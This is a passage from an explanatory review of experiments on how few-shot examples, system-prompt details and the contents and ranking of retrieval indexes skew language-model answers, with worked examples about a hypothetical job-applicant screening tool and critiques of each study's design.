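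If moving the examples changes a screening tool's answers but not its accuracy, the effect could be harmless or serious. Suppose the move changes 30 of 100 recommendations, correcting 15 mistakes and introducing 15 new ones. If equal numbers change in each direction, the tool invites as many people as before. But all 30 could change from "reject" to "invite", 15 for suitable applicants and 15 for unsuitable ones. Accuracy would again stay the same, but the share of applicants invited would rise by 30 percentage points. Neither the accuracy figures in these two studies nor Cobbina and Zhou's count of changed answers would show which had happened.

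Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only formatting details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between fields. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches many equivalent formats for the ones that give the highest and lowest accuracy. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that sensitivity dropped substantially once a prompt contained one example.

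### Measuring which way the answers lean

A few experiments show skew directly by reporting how often the model gives each label. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer surveys as people with given characteristics. One question, from an American travel survey, asked how the person had travelled and offered ten options. The model chose option 2 for 82.4% of respondents when every example in the prompt showed that option, 80.0% when the examples were selected at random, and 57.8% when no example showed it.

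The examples therefore changed the result by almost 25 percentage points, but option 2 stayed the most common answer even when no example mentioned it. The paper does not name the model that produced this result. Which prompt was the most skewed depends on how the respondents actually travelled. The researchers recommend balanced examples, but if most trips were by one mode, examples divided equally among the ten modes would misrepresent how common each was.

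Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a common arrangement in which one model grades another's answers. The grader, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, marked each answer to a question about a video "Yes" or "No". The researchers held the answers fixed and changed only the four graded examples in the grader's prompt. For comparison, two people had graded the same 200 answers, with another model settling their disagreements, and this consensus accepted 56.5%.

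| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

When given mostly "Yes" examples, the grader accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than the consensus did. Yet it agreed with the consensus more often than when it was given one of the balanced sets of examples. A developer who checked only agreement might therefore have chosen the prompt with by far the largest skew. On a second collection of videos, the grader given mostly "Yes" examples accepted 19.5 points more answers than the consensus did.

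The opposite mix had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader was already biased towards "Yes", so the "No" examples first had to offset that bias. But the balanced sets provide little evidence of such a bias, because with them the grader accepted slightly fewer of these answers than the consensus did.

The design is also weak because it used only one set of examples for each uneven mix of labels, and the set with mostly "Yes" labels also contained a different mix of question types. In a check with single examples, "Yes" examples led to acceptance rates 5 and 7 points higher than "No" examples on the two collections, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

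A quarter of the examples in the invented screening tool are invitations, the same proportion as in the prompt with one "Yes". The tool's six rejections would hardly lower the invitation rate if it behaved like this grader, but they could lower it a great deal if it behaved like GPT-3. The proportion of labels in a prompt is therefore a reason to test the tool, but it does not predict the result.

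Even one example can create or remove a skew in a model's answers. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five small open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They compared the mix of labels in the models' answers with the true mix using total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two to match.

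Without an example, the distance for Llama 3.1 was 14%. One example of implication cut it to 0.7%, while one neutral pair raised it to 30%. Gemma 2 started at 1.4%, and a single example of any kind, including the implication example that had corrected Llama, raised the distance to between 6% and 12%. The example's label had no statistically significant effect on Mistral's performance.

### More examples and newer models

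Adding examples to a prompt can make their order matter more, depending on the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) arranged the same examples in five random orders, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and measured how much accuracy varied. In classification tasks the variation stayed low. In maths problems and questions about detective stories, where each example included its reasoning, the variation grew as they added examples. This happened both in ordinary models and in models trained to reason before answering.

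Five orders give only a rough estimate of variation, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the trend reappeared with a different sample of examples. The researchers think the model learns a method from worked solutions, so each solution affects what it can learn from the next. This effect could matter for a screening tool whose examples include a recruiter's reasoning, although they did not test such a task.

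Accuracy can also fall when a prompt has too many examples. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models sorted software requirements into those that describe a function ("functional") and those that do not. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse as more were added. On the other dataset, GPT-4o used the "functional" label about 16% too often. It found 99% of the functional requirements, but only 85% of those it labelled functional really were. The experiment does not show whether the examples caused this skew.

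*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how a bias toward one label changes as the number of examples grows. It covers some conventional models as well as diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. When the models had to label texts "safe" or "unsafe", extra examples left the bias in place in two models, slowly reduced it in a third and reversed it in a fourth. When the bias was strong enough, no order of the examples removed it. *In-Context Fixation* found that order did matter in small models. One corrective example placed after seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example placed first had no effect.

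Models that reason before they answer may depend less on examples. Thieffry and Martinc asked five open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, to assign texts to reading levels, using prompts with either no examples or one example per level. When the models answered directly, the examples raised the correlation between the models' ranking of the texts and the official one by 0.080. When the models used built-in reasoning, the gain was only 0.016, a fifth as large. The difference was smaller on measures of whether each text got the right level, where the gain without reasoning was only about 1.3 times as large as the gain with it.

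The results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated one reasoning test, with one example per level, on different hardware, 23.1% of the answers changed and the correlation moved by 0.122. That movement is larger than the benefit of the examples in the direct condition, although averages over many tests should be steadier. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't rule out that a reasoning model could gain little from examples and still be biased towards their labels.

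There is little evidence on the largest commercial models. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1. Its main experiment reordered answer options, passages, documents and images. Each question was presented in six orders, and even the model that changed its answers least often, Gemini Pro 3.1, did so on an average of 13.4% of questions. Repeating a prompt without reordering it also changes some answers, but reordering changed substantially more in control runs on two Gemini models.

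The main experiment did not cover the order of few-shot examples, and its figures measure how often an answer changes, not whether the changes favour one label. The experiments that measured label shares used GPT-3, small open models or, in the survey study, a model that the paper does not name. They do not establish how far six rejections among eight examples would lower the invitation rate in a leading model of 2026. The trend towards steadier answers in larger models is encouraging, but it has exceptions, and in the coin-flip tests the larger models often overshot.

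## Experiments on which people appear in a prompt

When few-shot examples are decisions about people, each example pairs a kind of person with an outcome. Researchers write r_A for the share of examples from the disadvantaged group and r_Y for the share of examples with the favourable outcome.

Both proportions can be balanced even when the prompt links group to outcome. Suppose the developers cut the prompt to four past decisions, keeping the two invitations, both to people who trained at home, and two rejections of people who trained abroad. Now r_A and r_Y are both 1/2, but where an applicant trained fully predicts the outcome in these examples. To break the link, the developers swap two of the decisions so that each group has one invitation and one rejection.

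The formula for examples as evidence suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a model counts each group separately, and its prior for each group is worth one invitation and one rejection:

| Four examples | Chance of invitation, trained at home | Chance of invitation, trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 75% | (1 + 0)/(2 + 2) = 25% |
| After balancing | (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 50% | (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 50% |

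Real models don't count this neatly, and in experiments balancing has a much less certain effect.

### Changing one detail of the examples

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When all the examples in the prompt were women, half of them high earners, the model labelled women high earners 71% as often as men. When the researchers changed only the sex in every example to male, the figure fell to 59%. Relabelling a set of male examples as female raised it from 51% to 59%.

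When the researchers changed the incomes in the examples so that every woman was a high earner, the model labelled women high earners only 51% as often as men. It also recognised fewer of the real high earners, 47% instead of 68%. This is strange, because if the model treated examples as evidence of how common high earners are, a prompt full of them should make it predict high incomes more often. These tests used one set of women and one set of men, so other examples might give different results.

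### Six tasks and eight ways of choosing examples

Li and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They used census records to predict income, records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending, and credit card records to predict missed payments. They checked each dataset for gaps between two pairs of groups, for a total of six tasks. GPT-4o-mini received 16 examples with each case, and the test cases kept their natural proportions.

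The eight prompt-based methods were random selection, label flipping, three fixed mixes of examples, and, for each of those mixes, a search program that looked for good sets of examples. The table shows the statistical parity difference, which is the gap in percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The last column gives the average for eight conventional methods, which do not use a language model.

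| Task | No examples | Random examples | r_A = 1/2, r_Y = 1/2 | r_A = 1, r_Y = 1/2 | r_A = 1, r_Y = 1 | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Income, by race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| Reoffending, by race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 11.6 |
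| Credit, by sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Credit, by age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 3.5 |

No mix of examples was best on every task. In predictions of reoffending, the balanced mix almost eliminated the gap between the sexes but left most of the gap between races. Random examples produced a smaller gap than balanced ones on four of the six tasks. The search program's results also varied with the mix. In predictions of reoffending, it left a gap of 11 points between races when every example was a favourable outcome for the disadvantaged group, and 61 points when only half the outcomes were favourable.

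Differences of a few points are also unreliable. Examples with r_A and r_Y both equal to 1 gave the smallest gap of the three fixed mixes on both income tasks, but the balanced mix gave the smallest gap on both when the researchers repeated the tasks on random samples of 512 people.

A small gap can also mean that a model is hardly distinguishing between people. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of only 1.8 points on credit by age, but its average success rate across the two outcomes was 55.5%, close to the 50% it would score by giving everyone the same answer. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports a clearer case with small models that had no instruction training. Without examples, their income predictions were no better than chance and showed almost no racial gap. Adding examples, however they were chosen, made the predictions more accurate and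 introduced a racial gap.

Label flipping, which changes unfavourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group to favourable ones, cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on reoffending by race from 64% to 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy on income by race fell even more, from 83% to 54%, while the parity gap stayed at about 16 points. A developer who finds no real invitation in the files and invents one for a rejected applicant takes a similar risk.

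The conventional methods correct the training data of an ordinary statistical model, add a fairness goal to its training, adjust its outputs or combine several models. On average, they had a 48% smaller parity gap and 11% higher accuracy than the prompt-based methods. Nearly two thirds of the difference in parity came from predictions of reoffending compared by race. When those predictions were compared by sex, the average parity gaps were almost equal. Conventional methods also did better on the income tasks when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other newer models.

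Part of this advantage comes from access to data, since the conventional models learned from thousands of records and each prompt held 16. When the researchers corrected the full training data for bias and fine-tuned two small language models on it, the parity gap was 42% smaller than with prompting. Even so, fine-tuning was not significantly better than the conventional methods in any fairness comparison. All six tasks used tables of facts about people, but job applications contain free text, which is harder for conventional methods to use. The results therefore apply less to the screening tool's assessments than to a simple yes-or-no filter.

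### Why balanced test data makes gaps look smaller

Earlier studies of example selection had reported better results. Li and colleagues found that several of them, including the study by Hu and colleagues, used test data with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers with each outcome. They therefore tested the same methods on balanced and natural samples of the census records. The parity gap was 138% larger on the natural samples than on the balanced ones, the equal opportunity gap was 50% larger, and a third measure, which also counts people wrongly given the favourable label, was 36% larger.

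The effect on statistical parity is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model recognises 70% of high earners and mislabels 20% of low earners, in both sexes. If half of each sex are high earners, it labels 45% of men and 45% of women as high earners, and the gap is zero. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, the same model labels 35% of men and 25% of women as high earners. The gap is then 10 points, although the model treats men and women with the same income identically.

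Equal opportunity compares only people who really are high earners, so changing their share should not affect it in this way. The average gap between men and women hardly changed, at 9.3 points on balanced data and 8.9 on natural data. The gap by race rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, though some of that rise may be noise. A random sample of 512 people from these records probably includes only about a dozen high earners from racial minorities, so one different prediction would change their rate by about eight points.

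Tests on balanced data make it easier to see whether a model treats similar people alike, while tests on natural data show how many people from each group a company would invite.

### Two methods that choose examples for fairness

Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, proposed a method that chooses new examples for every 20 people it assesses. For each person, the software finds the 15 most similar past cases of the same sex. The closest one stands in for the person, because its true outcome is known, and the other 14 are candidates for the prompt. The software builds the prompt over ten rounds, each time adding a case similar to the person whose current examples work worst. It keeps the version with the lowest combined error on the 20 stand-ins:

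combined error = 0.5 × share of wrong predictions + 0.5 × parity gap

Averaged across four models, SMITE cut the parity gap between the sexes from 24 points with random examples to 16 on the income task, and from 22 to 19 on the reoffending task. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. Using the stand-ins themselves as examples, without the ten rounds, gave an income gap of 19 points, so much of the improvement on that task did not depend on the rounds. As written, the method makes 210 model calls to choose examples for 20 people. The paper reports its best result as a combined error of 0.148 for Llama 3 on income, but its own formula gives 0.195.

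Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, applied the same idea to medical images. Their method, FADS, picks equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and diagnosis, which avoids the flaw in the screening tool's four decisions. They tested it with a model that diagnosed glaucoma from eye scans and notes, and measured the difference in accuracy between the groups it diagnosed most and least accurately. Averaged over sex, race and ethnicity, the difference was 9.9 points without examples, 6.1 with random examples and 5.75 with FADS.

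FADS beat random selection by about a third of a point but did worse on race, with a gap of 7.1 points against 5.6 for random selection. Another table in the same paper reports a race gap of 4.15 points for FADS. That row matches the main table's figures for a different method, selection by similarity, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled.

Li, Gu and colleagues also found that gaps were larger where the examples were more demographically uneven, with a correlation of 0.67. They conclude that uneven examples cause the gaps, but the rarity of some groups in the data could produce part of the correlation by itself. Random examples will include few members of a rare group, and the test will also measure accuracy for that group less precisely.

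Test data explains only part of the disagreement between these studies and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. Chhikara and colleagues don't say whether their test cases were balanced, and their results don't make it clear. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on income was 71%, closer to the 74% that Li and colleagues measured on balanced data than to the 79% they measured on natural data. But its parity gap was 30 points, closer to the 26 points on natural data than to the 14 on balanced data.

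The choice of comparison matters at least as much. The experiments on SMITE and FADS compared them only with other ways of prompting, not with conventional methods. Li and colleagues found that, even on natural data, the prompt-based methods had a smaller average parity gap than a prompt without examples on five of the six tasks. Across the studies, examples often reduced a gap, but the evidence that a carefully chosen set reliably beats a random one is much weaker.

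### How much of the model's own bias remains

Examples may work unreliably because a model already has tendencies. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured those tendencies with sentences that mention two occupations and then "he" or "she". The model had to say which worker the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it after "he" than after "she". They did this from the model's raw word probabilities and again with prompts.

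Across four open models, the two sets of scores had correlations of at least 0.94. The researchers then gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 between 20 and 100 examples with different mixes of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. The correlation never fell below 0.90.

A high correlation does not mean that the examples had little effect. It shows that the same occupations remained the most skewed towards men or women, but if examples halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The average size of Llama's bias did change:

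| Prompt for Llama 3 | Average bias |
|---|---|
| No examples | 27.8% |
| 100 stereotyped examples | 30.6% |
| 100 counter-stereotyped examples | 20.6% |
| The same, with more examples of the most biased occupations | 15.1% |

Instructions gave mixed results. Asking the model to reconsider its answer slightly increased the bias. Telling it that most people in each occupation were of the opposite sex to the one stereotypically associated with it cut the bias to 9.3%, but this replaces one false generalisation with another. The strongest version of that instruction reversed the bias in three models and left it mostly unchanged in Falcon.

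A balanced prompt can reduce a bias without removing it, as the four decisions in the screening tool show. Suppose the model's prior is equivalent to two invitations and two rejections for people who trained at home, but one invitation and three rejections for people who trained abroad. Without examples, their chances of an invitation are 50% and 25%. With the unbalanced prompt, they are 67% and 17%, and with the balanced one, 50% and 33%. Balancing shrinks the gap from 50 points to 17, but only because the examples dilute the prior.

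A model's own bias can also favour Black applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with no few-shot examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively White names for a phone call 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Examples that offset the older model's bias could therefore widen the gap in a newer one, so a developer who changes models would need to repeat the test even if the prompt stays the same.

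### Demographic details in the system prompt

A system prompt may also describe the person using the tool. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such descriptions in *Position is Power*, using six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model a user's identity, such as Christian, socialist or union leader, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The model then described each of 50 demographic groups, and a separate program scored how negative the descriptions were, from 0 to 1.

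For each group, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative descriptions that different users received. In five of the six models, this difference was larger on average when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. It grew by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but barely changed for GPT-4o-mini (−0.003). Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of helping to preserve inequality when the system prompt gave the user's identity as "socialist", but described them neutrally when the user's message gave that identity.

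The models also ranked cases for scarce resources such as organ transplants. Here too, putting the identity in the system prompt usually moved the rankings further from those produced without an identity. In one example, after the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated Black American speech and swapped two patients in the ranking. The identity was the user's, so it should not have affected the patients' order.

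However, Neumann and colleagues changed more than the position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, whereas the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction encourages a model to adopt a point of view, which could account for much of the difference. A test of position alone would use the same sentence in both places.

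## Experiments on what a retrieval index contains

The documents in an index can skew a system's answers even if the prompt and the language model never change. In February 2025, Kim and colleagues tested this by measuring the collection, the search results, the language model and the finished system on the same scale, so that a skew can be traced from one part to the next.

### A formula for one retrieved document

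Their scale runs from −1 for men and liberal views to +1 for women and conservative views. They used 145 questions that asked for a famous person, with Wikipedia passages as the documents. They also used 200 political questions that each offered a liberal and a conservative answer, with political texts such as news articles and congressional newsletters as the documents. The language model received only the top-ranked document.

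Kim and colleagues describe the skew of the whole system, R, with a straight line:

R = s·E + L + ε

E is the skew of the retrieved documents. It includes any skew in the collection, because a search can return only what the collection holds. L is the skew of the language model's answers when it is given no documents. The sensitivity, s, is the share of a change in E that carries through to the answers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as how relevant the document is to the question.

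Retrieval had opposite effects on the two topics for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Topic | Retrieved documents (E) | Llama alone (L) | Llama with retrieval (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.25 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Politics | −0.43 | −0.85 | −0.50 |

To estimate s, the researchers needed search results with many different skews. They fine-tuned a small embedding model 120 times, 60 for each topic, to rank higher the documents that were about women or had conservative views. They then combined 20 versions per topic, spread across the range of skews, with each of six language models of 7 to 405 billion parameters.

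For all six models, R rose roughly linearly with E. The slope was steep for gender. For politics it was flatter and varied more between models, and R hardly changed for the two Gemma models. The documents could still influence a model with a strong lean of its own. Mistral scored −0.81 on politics without retrieval, but its R changed more than that of Gemma, which started much closer to zero.

### Why neutral search results can leave a skewed system

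If E is zero, the formula leaves R = L + ε, so the language model's own bias remains. Llama 8B gave balanced answers about people only when E was 0.38. If every retrieved document is about either a man or a woman, that means 69% are about women. On politics, its answers were balanced when E was 0.40. An engineer who balanced the search results would therefore still get answers from Llama 8B that favour men and liberal views.

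The balance points also show how large ε can be. On gender, a line from the original system (E = −0.25, R = −0.62) to the balanced one (E = 0.38, R = 0) has a slope of 0.98, which makes ε about 0.15. The same calculation for politics gives a slope of 0.60 and an ε of about 0.61. The liberal lean of the political documents contributed 0.60 × −0.43 = −0.26, which should have made Llama more liberal, but ε outweighed it and Llama moved 0.35 towards the centre.

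The wording of the prompt may account for part of that. When Llama received a political document, the prompt included an instruction to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT", while the prompt without a document only included an instruction to choose the best answer. The change from −0.85 to −0.50 therefore does not show that the documents were balanced.

The balance point for politics ranged from −0.22 for the larger Gemma model to 0.53 for Mistral, so a developer who changes language models would have to find it again. Kim and colleagues offer no way to find it without test questions. They could not balance one additional model, Qwen 2, on politics because it leaned strongly and documents barely affected it. Where the method worked, it reduced search quality only slightly. A simpler remedy, picking at random among the top eight documents, had no effect because most of them leaned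 the same way.

### Changing the collection

Kim and colleagues also varied the documents. They built small collections with equal numbers from each side (352 documents for gender and 2,564 for politics), then changed the mix and tested the largest Llama model. With the original embedding model, the skew of the answers rose linearly with the skew of the collection. This linear relation did not hold with an embedding model that they had tuned heavily towards one side. Small changes around an even mix did not shift the balance point, which suggests that a developer need not retune after every few uploads.

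Hu, Guan and colleagues had already varied the share of biased material in *No Free Lunch* (2024), building collections in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the samples were unfair. In one task, the unfair samples were school records that gave every girl a high reading score and every boy a low one. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, and found that 20% unfair samples was enough to elicit biased answers and that fairness generally worsened as the share rose.

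Hu and colleagues found that even when the collections contained no unfair samples, all four models predicted reading scores less fairly with retrieval than without it. The GPT models also became less fair on most categories of a test about social stereotypes. The researchers suggest that retrieved documents make a model more confident. With retrieval, the models chose "I do not know" less often and gave more stereotyped answers.

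Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, found a similar loss of caution. They gave Llama 3 a topic, a man and a woman unconnected to it, and options that included "Neither". Llama correctly chose "Neither" 52% of the time without documents but only 22% with ordinary retrieval. With retrieval, it also favoured one gender more strongly, in this case women.

In *No Free Lunch*, however, "clean" means only that the researchers added no unfair samples, so real differences between groups could remain. If girls in the real records scored higher on average, even accurate predictions would fail statistical parity. The paper also counts refusals as unbiased on the stereotype test, so a model that stops refusing can look less fair even if its lean has not changed.

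### Model size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped statements. They repeated the test with documents from Wikipedia and from ordinary web pages, which they retrieved with an embedding model:

| Model | Agreement without documents | With Wikipedia | With web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 43.1% | 57.1% |
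| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 35.6% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-flash | 13.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-plus | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three smallest models agree more often and the other four less often. The two Llama 3 models give the clearest comparison, because they belong to one family and agreed equally often without retrieval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model matters much more than the source or the search method. That holds for the larger models but not for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. With keyword search, it agreed with 16.7% of the statements when the source was Wikipedia and 40.7% when the source was web pages.

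Because every statement in the test was a stereotype, a small model that answers "yes" more often whenever its prompt is long would get the same result as one that had picked up prejudice from the documents. Including statements for which "yes" is the correct answer, or documents on unrelated subjects, would have distinguished these two explanations.

### Several documents at once

Most systems give the language model more than one document. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to cover this in their May 2026 paper on fairness-aware retrieval optimisation (FARO):

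R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

E₁ is the average skew of the documents in first place, E₂ of those in second place, and so on. Each weight w is how much the document in the corresponding place influences the answers. To estimate the weights, the researchers controlled which side supplied the document in each place and tried many combinations on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

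The weights differed between models. Llama relied most on the first documents, while Qwen relied more on later ones for gender and spread its weight fairly evenly for politics. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. The formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in political skew in combinations that the researchers had held back, but only 40% of the variation for Gemma on gender with five documents.

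The gender test shows how a skew can grow on its way through a system. Each question named an occupation and offered a man and a woman who had both worked in it. The scores translate into these shares:

| Stage | Men |
|---|---|
| Biographies in the collection | 75% |
| Top-ranked biographies | 90% |
| Llama's answers without documents | 54% |
| Llama's answers with one document | 90% |
| Llama's answers with five documents | 83% |

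Without retrieval, Llama's answers were almost balanced. When it was given one retrieved document, its answers were as skewed as the search results and more skewed than the collection.

Refusals can hide such a skew because they count as zero in the score. Among the questions Gemma answered, the skew grew from −0.79 with one document to −0.90 with five. But its overall score moved closer to zero, from −0.67 to −0.42, because it refused 14.5% of the questions with one document and 53.6% with five.

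FARO uses the weights to choose a better ranking. For each question, it gives every candidate document an adjusted score for each place:

adjusted score = relevance − (μ/N) × w × a

Here, a is +1 or −1 depending on the document's side, w is the weight of the place, N is the number of questions and μ sets the strength of the correction. The software tries many values of μ and keeps the most relevant ranking with a predicted skew between −0.1 and 0.1.

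The measured skew fell within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. With two documents, Llama's gender skew went from −0.80 to 0.02. Relevance dropped to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is the most relevant selection from the candidates and 0 the least. Correcting political skew usually reduced relevance less, because the political collection held equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements.

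### Equalising exposure

A balanced collection can still produce skewed search results. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) used 2,400 Wikipedia articles about women and 2,400 about men, covering 48 fields. GPT-4o-mini received the top five articles and named role models or influential people in a field. Women got 12.5% of the exposure in the search results and about 13% of the citations in the answers. The skew therefore arose in the search, where an embedding model can rank certain kinds of text higher.

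Tikoo compared ordinary ranking with three alternatives:

| Ranking method | Women's exposure | Women's share of citations | Correctly cited biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, favouring relevant articles | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for each sex | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random, corrected towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

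Women got less exposure than men even though about half the places were reserved for them, because they were mostly near the bottom of the ranking. If exposure falls with position as Singh and Joachims assumed, two women in fourth and fifth place get 28% of the exposure, close to the 29.2% that Tikoo measured.

The last method equalised exposure but overcorrected in the answers, and the share of correctly cited biographies fell by more than 25 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this drop to promoting less relevant articles. A developer might reasonably prefer the reserved places, which more than doubled women's share of citations without reducing accuracy. But the study used one language model and 80 trials per method, so the exact trade-off could differ elsewhere.

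### Which facts reach the answer

The experiments so far count which side an answer takes. An answer can also mislead by repeating one side's choice of true facts. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) tested for this with 1,907 questions about American news. Each question came with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from the centre and one from the right, and any of the three could answer it.

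GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from each article separately. Software split those answers into about 71,400 single facts. Around 47,000 appeared in more than one side's answer. Of the rest, the software labelled about 5,200 as slanted, meaning their selection or emphasis could sway a reader even if they were true. The researchers then gave other models all three articles and checked which facts appeared in the new answers.

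Llama 2 repeated 55.2% of the left's slanted facts, 56.5% of the centre's and 59.6% of the right's. All four ranked models repeated the right's slanted facts more often than the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Lai and colleagues call this selective amplification, but every model's confidence interval for the gap included zero. The evidence that models repeat slanted facts from all sides is much stronger than the evidence that they favour one side.

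Larger models were no better at leaving these facts out. The share of slanted facts rose for all three sides between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models, and between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This need not conflict with the results on stereotypes, because a capable model can recognise and reject a stereotype, while a slanted fact may be true and relevant, so there is little reason to drop it.

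Attempts to remove the slant mostly cut content from the answers. Training Llama 2 by direct preference optimisation reduced slanted facts from 7.9% to 2.6% of the facts in its answers, but the answers then covered 22.8% of the unslanted facts, down from 44.7%. The paper also reports that the trained model repeated a larger share of each side's slanted facts, which is hard to reconcile with shorter answers that contain a lower proportion of slanted facts.

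The labels are uncertain too, since the software agreed only moderately with human judgements of slant. "Centre" describes an outlet's position relative to others and doesn't mean its articles are neutral.

### Should an index reflect its sources?

One objection to much of this work is that an index should reflect its sources, even if they are unbalanced. If most recorded philosophers were men, a system that names men and women equally often misrepresents the record. When a recruiter asks what a company's current rule is, the company's handbook also deserves more weight than a complaint about it. Zhao and colleagues partly agree. They designed their questions so that both answers were equally good, and they say that equal shares are not a general requirement.

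The objection is persuasive against a fixed 50–50 target, but it doesn't justify the results of these experiments, because the systems didn't reflect their sources either. Llama's answers contained 90% men when the collection contained 75%, and women received only an eighth of the exposure from an evenly split collection. Anyone who wants an index to reflect its sources should want to correct both imbalances.

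The choice of sources also matters. If the screening tool's index leaves out the staff committee's objections, even a faithful summary of it gives an incomplete picture of opinion in the company. That is acceptable when a recruiter asks whether the company recognises a foreign certificate, but it is a fault when the recruiter asks whether the company should. Because the right reference depends on the question, no single mix of documents will suit every use of an index.

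### What these designs leave out

Kim and colleagues used only one document, so they could not observe what a model does when its sources disagree. Zhao and colleagues could, but their formula adds up the influence of each position as if the documents did not affect one another. A document that rebuts the one above it, or repeats it almost word for word, might have a very different effect from what the formula predicts for its position.

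Both studies also made the model name one person or pick one of two options. This forced choice may exaggerate how closely a system's answers follow a document, because a system that writes a paragraph can present two views.

A score based on two groups cannot represent a third position. Suppose the logistics company could accept foreign certificates, reject them, or accept them after a practical test. If acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, an index whose documents all recommend the test would get a 0, the same score as an index split evenly between acceptance and rejection, although a recruiter would get very different advice from the two.

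## Experiments on splitting, embedding and ranking documents

Two teams can start with the same documents and build indexes that favour different ones, because each team may clean, chunk, embed and rank the documents differently.

### Cleaning and filtering

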